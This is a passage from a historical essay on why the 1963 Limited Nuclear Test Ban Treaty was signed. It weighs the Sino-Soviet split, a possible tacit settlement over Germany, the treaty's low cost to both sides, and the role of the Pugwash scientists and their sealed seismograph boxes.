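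Sergey Radchenko, who has also worked in both countries' archives, puts more weight on pride. In the Wilson Center's *Two Suns in the Heavens*, a summary of a talk on the split, he says the main irritant was Soviet leaders' "unequal treatment" of the Chinese. The test ban was an example of what the Chinese resented, because three countries that already had the bomb were telling everyone else not to test one. In a later book, Radchenko argues that Soviet leaders craved American recognition as equals. A treaty that the Americans came to Moscow to negotiate would have pleased Khrushchev for that reason, even without a Chinese rival to impress. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues), Kathryn Stoner objects that this focus on leaders' personalities neglects domestic politics and economics, which were the CIA's first concern in 1963.

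By the summer, the quarrel with China had probably both removed a reason for Khrushchev to refuse the treaty and given him another reason to want it. The archival histories support the first claim better than the second, which still rests mainly on Zhukov's remarks and on Soviet propaganda after the signing.

### How Cuba made the quarrel worse

The missile crisis may also have contributed to the treaty indirectly, by damaging Soviet relations with China. Beijing accused Khrushchev of adventurism for sending the missiles to Cuba and of capitulation for withdrawing them. The second accusation was taking shape before he agreed to do so. The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* quotes a CIA report of 26 October that Beijing was grumbling about a "weak-kneed" Moscow.

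These charges hurt Khrushchev because each was partly true. Before the Cuban crisis, the argument about peaceful coexistence had been fairly abstract. Afterwards the Chinese could point to a case in which he had trusted an American president's word and gained little that he could show in public. He was still defending himself the following July, when the Soviet party insisted in its reply to the Chinese that Kennedy's government had shown "a certain reasonableness" over Cuba. A treaty would be better evidence of that reasonableness than a secret promise about missiles in Turkey.

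Khrushchev could have answered the charge of weakness by getting tougher. According to the CIA analysts, he seemed to lean that way during the winter, when he warned that defense needs would limit any increase in consumption. But they also thought Soviet leaders had learned from Cuba that renewed pressure on the West would gain little and be riskier than ever. That left diplomatic success as the more promising answer to Mao. On this view, the crisis still helped cause the treaty, but largely by humiliating Khrushchev in front of other communists, and his fear of nuclear war mattered less than in the catalyst account.

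The quarrel, however, would probably have become as bad without Cuba. Soviet aid had ended well before the crisis, and in 1961 Moscow broke off relations with Albania, China's ally in Europe. Yafeng Xia, who introduces the reviews of Lüthi's book, thinks the disagreements were inevitable, because the Soviet Union had become an established power with a stake in the existing order, while China was poor, excluded from the United Nations and had little to lose from confrontation. If that is right, Beijing would have denounced a test ban in 1963 even without the missile crisis, and Khrushchev would have had much the same reasons to sign one over its objections. Cuba gave the Chinese a better argument, and may have brought the final break forward by some months.

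## The view that the real bargain was about Germany

While Harriman was sounding out Khrushchev about China in July 1963, their delegations were also arguing about Germany. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks Germany was the more important subject. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he presents the test ban as the one formal part of a larger, unwritten settlement in Europe.

Germany was divided in 1963. West Germany, governed from Bonn, belonged to NATO and hosted American troops. East Germany belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, and no Western government recognized it as a state. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, protected by American, British and French garrisons. Since 1958 Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the garrisons' right to stay.

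### The argument in steps

Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out the thesis before criticizing it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moscow feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and doubted that NATO could keep the country under control.
2. Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin partly to make the Americans deal with this danger.
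3. By 1963 Washington also wanted West Germany to remain non-nuclear. American troops would stay there, both to defend the country and to restrain it.
4. Both sides would accept the division of Germany, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.
5. The test ban sealed these terms, because Bonn would have to sign it.

Bonn's signature on the test ban mattered because it would be West Germany's first promise to the Soviet Union about nuclear weapons. In 1954 West Germany had pledged not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, but it made that pledge only to its allies. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer maintained that the pledge might lapse if circumstances changed.

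### A fleet meant to prevent a German bomb

In 1963 the quarrel over West German weapons centered on the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. West Germany and the United States would each pay about 40 percent of the cost, and the other members would pay the rest. By June 1963 only West Germany had agreed to join.

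American officials meant the fleet to discourage West Germany from seeking its own nuclear weapons. Britain and France already had theirs, and West Germany might eventually want the same, or get help from France, with which it had signed a treaty of cooperation in January. A share in a common force would give West Germany some status without a national bomb. The Wilson Center's *Discussion between Soviet Marshal V. V. Kuznetsov and the SED Politburo* (1963) records Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, telling East Germany's leaders that October how Rusk had repeatedly made this argument to Soviet diplomats.

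The Soviets thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to controlling nuclear weapons. The American veto might not last. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defense minister, talked openly of persuading Washington to give it up once the fleet existed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF Pin the Past*. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish communist leader, also feared that Bonn's money would buy it second place in the Western alliance, as he explained in a letter to Khrushchev translated in *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1963-1965* (Selvage, 2001). Both views were reasonable, since a share in the fleet could have satisfied Bonn or made it want more.

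### Fear of Germany and pressure on Berlin

Soviet fear of a West German bomb was real. At the Geneva test ban talks in February 1963, Kuznetsov attacked both the planned fleet and the Franco-German treaty, according to Papers Past's *Test-Ban Talks Surprise Russian Proposals*. A memorandum in the Czech archives, probably written in May, is better evidence because it was not meant for the public. According to the Wilson Center's *Undated, untitled memorandum on Soviet-US Negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1963), the key Soviet goal was to keep West Germany from controlling nuclear weapons.

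However, the memorandum concerns a different negotiation. The two superpowers had been discussing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1962. Soviet officials pursued their worries about Germany mainly in those talks, so they did not need a test ban to raise the subject.

It is less clear that this fear explains the pressure on Berlin. According to *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig 2016), an edition of Soviet records, Khrushchev wanted to force the Western powers out of the city to show Western Europeans that the United States would not protect them, which would undermine NATO. Threatening Berlin was also an odd way to keep West Germany from wanting nuclear weapons, since it gave Bonn more reason to want them. Khrushchev may have had both motives, but if he mainly wanted to break up NATO, he is unlikely to have bargained for American troops to stay in Germany.

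### Kennedy's willingness to give up the fleet

The thesis looks stronger on the American side, because Kennedy was prepared to trade away the Multilateral Force. Early drafts of Harriman's instructions for Moscow said that the West might look for alternatives to the force if both superpowers agreed to keep any more of their allies, including China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Supporters of the force objected. Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, warned against appearing to deal with Moscow behind the allies' backs. The final instructions said only that the force was consistent with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

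But on 10 July Kennedy saw Harriman alone. According to the record of their meeting, which Lahti quotes, Harriman was to start with the official line but could decide for himself whether to hint that "in certain circumstances we might not need to go forward" with the fleet. He was to make no specific promise. In a note four years later, Harriman recalled that he had called the fleet a "sweetener" and that Kennedy had replied that it would be "a great relief to get rid of that".

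Contrary to the thesis, what Kennedy wanted in return was help against a Chinese bomb, which Khrushchev would not give. Berlin was barely a factor. Gromyko did not want to discuss a nonproliferation treaty either, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to give up the fleet. If Soviet leaders mainly wanted a guarantee about West Germany from these talks, it is strange that they avoided discussing the treaty through which the Americans were ready to offer one.

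### The non-aggression pact

In his speech of 2 July, Khrushchev also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact alongside the test ban. NATO's members had already made similar pledges on their own, so the pact would have added little to anyone's security. But it concerned Germany because East Germany would have been a party to it, and Bonn believed Moscow wanted the West to accept the division of Germany as permanent.

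Gromyko was still stressing the pact's importance on 18 July, according to the U.S. Department of State. Harriman and Hailsham said they had to consult their allies first. They also suggested that a pact might cover access to West Berlin, and that the governments could consider Germany's borders in the same context. These terms were close to those in Trachtenberg's account, but the Soviet negotiators strongly opposed the part that would have protected West Berlin and turned it down.

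Khrushchev explained his tactics to Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, on 23 July. According to the Soviet record, which Wettig prints in German translation, he said that the Western governments had asked from the start to keep the pact and the test ban separate, and that his own side had not formally linked them but had been deliberately vague about it. He added that Harriman had hinted that the Americans might be accommodating about where and when to sign the treaty if Moscow clearly separated the two questions. The treaty was signed in Moscow, but Khrushchev never got the pact.

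### Adenauer's anger and West Germany's signature

The ceremony infuriated Adenauer. On the morning of the signing, 5 August, he received the US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and opened with a 57-minute speech. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* reports the conversation. Adenauer asked why the Americans had not made Gromyko come to Washington. He said Hailsham always lived far removed from the Holy Spirit. He predicted that the treaty would turn out to be a Soviet success.

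Adenauer's main objection concerned East Germany. The treaty allows each party to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", so he argued that if East Germany signed, the other parties would be recognizing its sovereignty. He said that Washington had sold this concession "too cheaply, much too cheaply".

American officials thought the treaty's three depositaries had solved this problem, since East Germany would sign only in Moscow. Kennedy also pointed out that governments that did not recognize each other had previously signed the same agreements. According to Time's *Cold War*, his example was the truce in Laos, which the United States and Communist China had both signed. Bonn also complained about a lack of consultation. On 24 June, Kennedy had briefed Adenauer on the coming talks, but the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy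 and German Chancellor Adenauer* (1963) shows that he was not very optimistic about them.

In the embassy's report, Adenauer did not complain that the treaty would deprive West Germany of a nuclear option. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because a chancellor would be unlikely to admit such a grievance to an American defense secretary. Among themselves, other West German officials worried that the treaty amounted to a non-nuclear pledge to countries outside the alliance. Bonn's ambassador in Moscow opposed signing because he thought that only Soviet fear of German nuclear weapons made a deal on reunification possible. This is some of the best evidence for Trachtenberg's view, because it shows that at least some West German diplomats thought their government was about to give up something the Soviets valued.

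Kennedy left Bonn little choice, telling the West Germans that a refusal would lead to a catastrophe. McNamara flew home and described his meeting with Adenauer to the president the same day, in a conversation listed in the JFK Library's *Meetings* (1963). The next day Kennedy wrote to Adenauer, asking for the trust he had shown the previous administration and hinting that some Americans did not trust Germans either. He also told Rusk, who was about to visit Bonn, to make clear that the president disliked hearing that John Foster Dulles had been wiser. Washington refused to attach a note about recognition to the treaty, but Kennedy and Rusk gave the Senate the assurance that Bonn wanted.

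Adenauer had given McNamara the impression that he would do nothing definite before the West German parliament returned in October, but West Germany signed on 19 August, in all three capitals. So the thesis is right that Bonn would have to sign. Trachtenberg explains that Bonn had no other possible ally, because France was too weak to replace the United States and Moscow opposed a strong, independent Germany.

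By signing the treaty, Bonn gave up the right to help France with tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water. But a country that signed could still build a bomb, as Israel did after signing on 8 August. The American ambassador to Israel reported that the Israelis thought they gave up nothing by signing.

### Did Soviet leaders think they had settled the German question?

The Soviet records contain only a little evidence that Khrushchev saw the test ban as a way to constrain West Germany. The clearest passage is in his conversation with Ulbricht on 23 July. The Western negotiators wanted the treaty to invite other countries to join, and Gromyko worried that the Chinese would take offense. Khrushchev favored the invitation, saying that the world public would welcome it and that it would be very useful with regard to France and West Germany. But he was talking to a German communist, who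 would have wanted to hear this, and he did not dwell on the point.

Soviet diplomats' statements after the signing are harder to reconcile with the thesis. On 11 October Kuznetsov told the East German leadership that the main Soviet goal was to bind West Germany's hands, and he spoke of this as something still to be done. "Currently, no obstacle exists to the proliferation of nuclear weapons," he said. East Germany's foreign minister, Lothar Bolz, observed that nobody had yet linked the test ban to nonproliferation. Kuznetsov was seeking support for a nonproliferation treaty, so he had a reason to play down the test ban. Even so, he would hardly have spoken this way if his government believed the ban had settled the matter.

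Gomułka was deeply suspicious of Soviet policy on Germany, and he did not think the test ban had settled the German question either. In his letter to Khrushchev of 8 October, he treated the ban as a first step toward disarmament that had needlessly angered China. He still expected West Germany to gain access to nuclear weapons through NATO.

Moscow also kept protesting against the Multilateral Force. A Soviet statement that October warned of the danger of West German access to nuclear weapons "in whatever form", according to a news report in Papers Past. In private, however, Soviet diplomats had just told Warsaw that they would sign a nonproliferation treaty that did not ban the force, provided the Americans kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Selvage argues that Khrushchev wanted such a treaty to increase the pressure on China. Gomułka objected, and Ulbricht complained that Moscow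 had let up on its propaganda against the force. Moscow may have meant its public protests partly to reassure these allies. Kuznetsov argued that once a treaty had restricted West Germany, the communist governments could oppose the force from a stronger position.

In January 1964 Khrushchev seemed to accept the American argument that the fleet would keep West Germany from building its own bomb. That summer his son-in-law, Alexei Adzhubei, visited West Germany and met Franz Josef Strauss, a former defense minister vilified in Soviet propaganda. Over beer, Adzhubei told Strauss that Moscow would just as soon give the Germans a hundred hydrogen bombs and let them deal with the Chinese. Adzhubei was known for drinking and talking too much, so the remark is not evidence of policy, but it is hard to imagine it coming from someone close to a leader who feared a German bomb above everything else.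 After Khrushchev fell, the Soviet government took a firm line again late in 1964. By then China had tested its own bomb, so Moscow had less reason to make concessions for a nonproliferation treaty.

Western governments also treated the question as open. In December 1963 the State Department was considering concessions the West might make in a future European settlement, including dropping the Multilateral Force and agreeing to prevent German control of nuclear weapons. That month the West German foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, told Rusk that Bonn would consider a nonproliferation treaty only after the force existed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the American-Soviet agreement on nuclear sharing in NATO to 1964–66. The treaty that most West German conservatives came to resent was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Krieger's *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (1995)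 describes the view of one of them, who thought it froze their country in an inferior position.

Soviet forces delayed American and British troops on the autobahn to Berlin in October 1963, and Soviet officials still told Western visitors that the garrisons had to go. But Khrushchev had stopped setting deadlines, and his officials indicated that the Berlin Wall had already made the situation tolerable for them. The wall dated from 1961, so this calmer attitude did not depend on the test ban.

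### Trachtenberg's answers and Mastny's question

Trachtenberg argues that the test ban, West Germany's nuclear status and West Berlin's freedom became linked. He does not claim that the two governments wrote down the whole bargain, and he accepts that Moscow would make no formal promise about Berlin. The title of his final chapter, "A Settlement Takes Shape", suggests something more gradual than a deal.

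He also answers those who think China mattered more. He argues that Washington wanted China included in a nonproliferation agreement partly because an agreement without it would obviously have been aimed at West Germany. Once China refused, he says, the Americans needed something else in return for keeping West Germany non-nuclear, and that was Soviet acceptance of a free West Berlin. This argument is ingenious, but it understates how much Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb for its own sake. It also assumes that Soviet leaders accepted a free West Berlin, which they never clearly did.

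One conversation supports him fairly well. In Moscow that August, Rusk told Khrushchev that the United States did not want the Germans to control nuclear weapons, and that American forces in West Germany brought stability. These were two of the main terms of the supposed bargain, but Khrushchev gave no matching commitment on Berlin. When the British argued that a general settlement was impossible for the time being, Rusk said none was urgently needed.

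Lahti finds the evidence mixed and the thesis somewhat exaggerated, which seems fair. Europe was calmer after 1963, and the arrangement that lasted was much like the one the book describes. A historian can reasonably call that a settlement, but this does not show that either Kennedy or Khrushchev signed the test ban to bring it about, since both governments still thought they might negotiate a German settlement later.

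Mastny (2008) asks in the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was "a missed opportunity for Détente", meaning a wider relaxation of the Cold War. The question is hard to reconcile with a completed bargain, because governments cannot have missed a settlement they had already reached.

There is a case that Kennedy and Khrushchev missed an opportunity, probably for an earlier nonproliferation treaty. In July Kennedy was willing to sacrifice the Multilateral Force to get a nonproliferation agreement, and in October Khrushchev was willing to tolerate the force to get one. Gromyko then asked the Americans only to promise that they would abandon it some day, and they refused. Lahti suggests that disputes inside each capital and alliance made both leaders too guarded to show what they wanted. A wider agreement on Germany was much less likely, because Khrushchev had not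 given up his demands on Berlin.

### What this view leaves to the crisis

If the German question was already pushing the superpowers toward an understanding, the missile crisis mainly affected when they reached it. Khrushchev had intended to reopen the Berlin question once his missiles were in Cuba, so having to withdraw them was also a defeat over Berlin. In a related argument, McNamara told Adenauer that growing American military strength had made the response in Cuba possible and had forced Moscow to change its behavior toward the West.

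Wettig gives the crisis a larger role, but his account contradicts Trachtenberg's. He argues that after Cuba, Khrushchev kept his aims in Germany but stopped making other agreements wait for them, and that separating the test ban from Germany made it possible to sign. Khrushchev did this because the crisis had shown him he was too weak to force the German issue, not because he had a new fear of accidental war.

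But the change may have begun before the crisis. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a German peace treaty in October 1961, and he had set Germany aside when he offered a test ban in September 1962. He also did not stop using pressure immediately after the crisis. Between 10 February and the end of March 1963, Soviet authorities repeatedly declared the air routes to West Berlin closed for maneuvers and staged near-collisions with aircraft, but gave up without gaining anything.

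The crisis may even have made a bargain over Germany less likely. The political scientist James Richardson, whom Lahti cites, argued that after Cuba the Americans were more confident and Soviet pressure on Berlin was weaker, so Washington no longer needed a Berlin settlement. If he was right, Kennedy had less reason to offer Moscow anything over Germany in the summer of 1963 than a year earlier.

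## The view that the treaty passed because it cost both sides little

If neither side gave up much by signing, the treaty can be explained without a dramatic cause. On this view, the superpowers had learned most of what they wanted from open-air tests by the end of 1962 and could go on developing weapons underground. Kennedy and Khrushchev could therefore make a popular gesture while giving up little. Kimball and Boese similarly write that the treaty did not impede either country's weapons development but "merely drove it underground".

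American officials had made versions of this argument since 1958. That March, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe predicted that by the end of the year the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a test ban would preserve its advantage. State Department analysts thought Moscow probably saw a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Burr and Montford summarize both documents.

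### What Washington gave up

In July 1962 McNamara sent Kennedy a comparison of the military balance with and without a test ban. According to Burr and Montford, McNamara expected a comprehensive ban to favor the United States because it would slow research on both sides and so preserve the American lead in designing small weapons with large yields. He thought a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

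Only a comprehensive ban would have frozen the American lead, since under a limited ban Soviet designers could test underground too and catch up. But Burr and Montford report that in the summer of 1963 McNamara told Adenauer the limited treaty would secure for the Americans nuclear technology that Moscow could never acquire. He was trying to calm an angry ally, and his own government's experts disagreed with him. On 30 July, the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) predicted that years of unlimited underground testing would let the Soviet Union overcome the American lead in light warheads, and that both countries would eventually run into the same physical limits.

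The agency compared the two sides by yield-to-weight ratio, the explosive force a designer can get from each pound of warhead. It matters because a missile can lift only so much. These were the ratios each side could reach after the tests of 1961 and 1962, without testing further:

| Warhead weight (pounds) | United States (kilotons per pound) | Soviet Union (kilotons per pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
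| 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 25,000 | No modern design | 4.0 |

The Soviet Union led in enormous weapons, which had limited military use. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could build a 100-megaton bomb but probably had no missile that could carry it to the United States. Such a bomb would also be an inefficient way to attack missiles in reinforced silos. A 1.2-megaton explosion would severely damage an American Minuteman silo from 0.43 miles away, and a 100-megaton explosion would do so from 1.9 miles. Multiplying the explosive force by more than eighty multiplies the distance by less than five, so a country that wanted to destroy silos would do better to improve its aim. The United States could also have designed a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without more tests.

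John McCone, who by then ran the CIA, was more worried. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, McCone (1963) concluded on 2 July that a test ban would put the United States at a disadvantage in strategic weapons, because the Soviets would keep their lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. He seems to have had a comprehensive ban in mind. Even so, he doubted that the Soviets would use their largest warheads against silos, and he expected the United States to have three or four times as many missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he said he could not oppose an atmospheric ban because he had favored one since 1959.

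### The Joint Chiefs change their answer

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing energetically "in all environments". On 16 July, the day after the Moscow talks opened, they called a treaty of the kind Khrushchev had proposed "militarily disadvantageous". Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) listed what the country would lose. It would be unable to study very large explosions, find out how well its silos would survive a nearby blast and the accompanying electromagnetic pulse, or test whether its missiles would get through Soviet defenses. The Chiefs also regretted losing training exercises with live tactical nuclear weapons.

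Four weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 12 August, they still thought that the United States would never catch up in very high yields, and that the Soviets could probably catch up in small tactical weapons. But they were less worried about cheating. In July they had warned that secret tests could bring the Soviets progress that the United States could not match, but now they called such progress "a relatively minor factor". The CIA's briefing between the two papers may have helped reassure them, since the agency said that any atmospheric test worth the risk would have to be fairly large, and so easy to detect.

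The Chiefs also changed their criteria. In July they asked whether the treaty would harm America's relative military strength, doubted that it would pass that test, and said that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. In August they made such considerations a formal criterion, so that advantages elsewhere could compensate for military losses. They found those advantages in a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing, some restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons, and lower world tension.

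The Chiefs thought the treaty had modest disadvantages but was worth having. They could accept those disadvantages because they believed the United States was clearly ahead in its overall ability to wage strategic nuclear war. According to a speech in the Senate debate, reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963), all but one of the witnesses who testified to the Senate also believed that the United States had nuclear superiority.

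The August statement was also a political document, and the Chiefs knew what the president wanted. At a National Security Council meeting on 9 July, their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, had questioned the value of an atmospheric ban, and Kennedy had replied that the question was settled. In a recording quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Kennedy worried that the Chiefs might meet and take a formal position against even an atmospheric ban, and that the news would leak while Harriman was in Moscow.

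### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price".

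The underground program mattered most, because it let the laboratories continue much of the work that the treaty might have stopped. In July the Chiefs had worried that the country had nowhere to test megaton weapons underground. The United States later found a site on Amchitka Island, Alaska, where it exploded a device of nearly five megatons in 1971.

The cost of the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests is easier to estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up a plan in February 1963, before the White House decided to negotiate a limited treaty. The commission asked for a great deal, including a new laboratory to study weapons effects, and did not get all of it. But it and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff available, with facilities in Nevada, Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The tests they prepared for never took place, and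 Congress ended the program in 1993. According to Burr and Montford, it had by then cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, or roughly $50 million to $100 million a year.

This money is evidence against the claim that the treaty cost nothing, although it was small compared with the cost of the weapons themselves. Kennedy also won the military's acceptance partly by promising, through the safeguards, that the treaty would change little. The Chiefs said their most serious reservation was that "euphoria in the West" would weaken the country's willingness to spend on defense, and the safeguards committed the government to keep spending.

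### What Moscow gave up

Soviet scientists had just finished an enormous amount of testing. In September 1961, American officials thought the Soviets wanted smaller warheads, weapons for missile defense and a trigger for a huge bomb. The US embassy in Moscow thought they also wanted designs that used less nuclear material for the same effect. By the end of 1962 the Soviet Union had made progress on several of these goals. That year it tested new designs of 13 and 24 megatons that the CIA believed existing missiles could carry. It also kept its lead in very high yields under the treaty, since the United States could not easily test such weapons underground.

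The treaty's main disadvantage for Moscow was its reliance on underground testing, which is more expensive than testing in the open air and of which the Soviet Union had done almost none. The Joint Chiefs considered American experience an initial advantage. But the CIA thought the Soviets could work around the limits on size by testing at perhaps 200 kilotons and using the results to design a megaton warhead, as American designers had done for Minuteman.

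These are rough American estimates of Soviet gains and losses. The CIA put its measurement error at 20 to 30 percent for tests above 100 kilotons and 40 to 100 percent for smaller ones. It also warned that it tended to credit the Soviets with the most they could possibly have. Soviet officials may have seen the treaty differently, since in August 1962 they had called the limited draft a loophole for the American arms race.

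### How many tests there were before and after

Nuclear testing fell from its peak after the treaty but remained routine. The table below gives the number of tests in the atmosphere, at high altitude or under water before each slash, and the number of underground tests after it. Published counts differ slightly, mainly over small safety experiments.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Total |
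|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 / 15 | 34 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 0 / 10 | 58 / 1 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 71 |
| 1962 | 39 / 57 | 78 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 / 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 60 |
| 1965 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 58 |
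| 1966 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 18 | 0 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 76 |
| 1967 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 17 | 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 64 |
| 1968 | 0 / 56 | 0 / 17 | 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 79 |
| 1969 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 67 |
| 1970 | 0 / 39 | 0 / 16 | 0 | 8 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 64 |

The 178 tests of 1962 are still the record for a single year, but that year alone is a misleading baseline because both superpowers were making up for the moratorium and perhaps hurrying in case a ban came. The world averaged about 67 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with about 74 in the five years before 1963, which included the moratorium. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* lists only 24 for 1955 and 33 for 1956, around the time the campaign against testing began.

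The treaty affected the three original parties very differently. The United States had already conducted 67 of its 106 tests in 1961 and 1962 underground. Britain had not tested in the open air since 1958 and, as the Acronym Institute notes, had tested jointly with the Americans in Nevada since 1962, so it gave up almost nothing. The Soviet Union had carried out 136 of its 138 tests in 1961 and 1962 above ground or under water. It had to change its methods almost completely, and conducted only 23 tests in 1964 and 1965 combined. It did eventually adapt, and *Nuclear Testing Chronology* lists 496 Soviet underground tests, all but two of them after the country signed the treaty.

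### How deep the cooperation was

In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes cheats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments may keep many treaties because those treaties require little. The more a treaty requires, the more each party could gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the treaty needs.

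The 1963 treaty looks shallow by this standard. It has no inspectors, and the main penalty for cheating is that the other parties may leave. CNA studied other American and Soviet attempts at nuclear cooperation and likewise found that they usually produce modest results and preserve the existing balance of advantage. The treaty fits this pattern fairly well. The Soviets kept their lead in giant bombs, the Americans kept theirs in smaller weapons for the time being, and neither side had to scrap anything.

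However, the treaty did more to limit what scientists could learn than to limit the number of tests. The United States, at least, still averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970. But the designers of a missile defense needed to know how badly a nuclear warhead exploding high above the earth could black out radar. The Soviets had conducted only six tests above 100,000 feet and the Americans ten. The CIA thought that neither side had enough data to be confident in a defense, and that both would have to overbuild any system they deployed, at greater cost.

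Critics of the treaty said this hurt the United States more. Time's *Defense* quoted one who believed the Soviets were ahead in missile defense. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the Soviets were further advanced, but said the American system did not depend on atmospheric tests, so the treaty would make little difference to the gap. Kennedy had recently told reporters that an effective defense was beyond both countries. If he was right, the treaty mostly stopped research on a weapon that would not have worked, though it was still a sacrifice for the officers and scientists who thought it would.

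The Chiefs' resistance is probably the best evidence that the treaty had some depth, since they are unlikely to have bargained so hard over something they considered worthless. Some of that resistance may have reflected institutional interest, because the safeguards brought the laboratories money and work. There is less evidence about the Soviet military. Burr and Montford write that it pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium in 1961, but that does not show how hard it fought the treaty two years later.

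The treaty had its largest effect on fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union set off 117 nuclear explosions above ground or under water in 1962 and none after the treaty took effect. Without a treaty, at least one side would probably have resumed open-air testing within a few years, and the other would probably have followed. Both had paused from 1958 to 1961 and then tested more than ever, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to test in every environment. The two countries might still have stopped without a treaty, because Kennedy had already promised in June 1963 not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and the Soviets had apparently paused as well. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but people benefited a good deal from having less fallout in their milk.

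### Why a low price does not give a date

Both sides had much less to lose from a limited ban after about the end of 1962, which helps to explain why they did not sign one earlier. When Kennedy and Macmillan met in Bermuda in December 1961, their experts thought the United States was still ahead overall, but warned that the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if it did no atmospheric testing of its own. Kennedy's tests in 1962 eased that worry, and the Soviet series ended that December.

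This view does not explain why the two sides signed in the summer of 1963. The treaty already required little of either side in January, yet Khrushchev kept refusing a three-environment ban for months. Soviet experience with underground testing had not improved by July, when he dropped his demand for a moratorium. The treaty was not about to require much more of them either, so both sides could have signed much the same one in 1964 or 1965.

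If both sides gave up little by signing the treaty, the missile crisis is also less necessary to explain it. Leaders may need a severe fright before they accept an agreement that requires major concessions, but they can accept one that requires few for more ordinary reasons, such as wanting to embarrass China or please voters. The crisis may still have persuaded them, since they would have needed less persuading.

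## Scientists and private go-betweens: did they make the difference?

Even an agreement that requires few concessions needs someone to propose it and carry it between governments that distrust each other. In 1962 and 1963, several people outside normal diplomatic channels tried to do this, including scientists who met their foreign counterparts at conferences, an American magazine editor, and two designers of Soviet hydrogen bombs. If they made the difference, private contacts, many of which began before October 1962, may explain the treaty better than the fright of the missile crisis does.

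### Sealed boxes in place of inspectors

Scientists from East and West met at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first in July 1957. In 1962 the movement held two conferences in England. About 50 people discussed disarmament in Cambridge in late August, and about 200 met in London from 2 to 7 September. Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who went to both thought the smaller meeting much more useful. But the black box proposal came out of the London conference, where three American and three Soviet scientists signed it.

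A black box was a sealed case of seismographs, left unstaffed in a region where earthquakes were common. An international body or the other side would supervise the equipment and collect the records. The case was sealed because neither government trusted records from the other's own stations. Since nobody would live at the site, the host country would have no resident foreigners to suspect of spying.

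The two governments disagreed about what the boxes were for. In January 1963 the chief Soviet delegate at Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, said they were only a check on each country's own network, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Three would be enough for that. The Americans hoped the boxes would also identify many suspicious tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit. That would take many more boxes, placed where the earthquakes happened.

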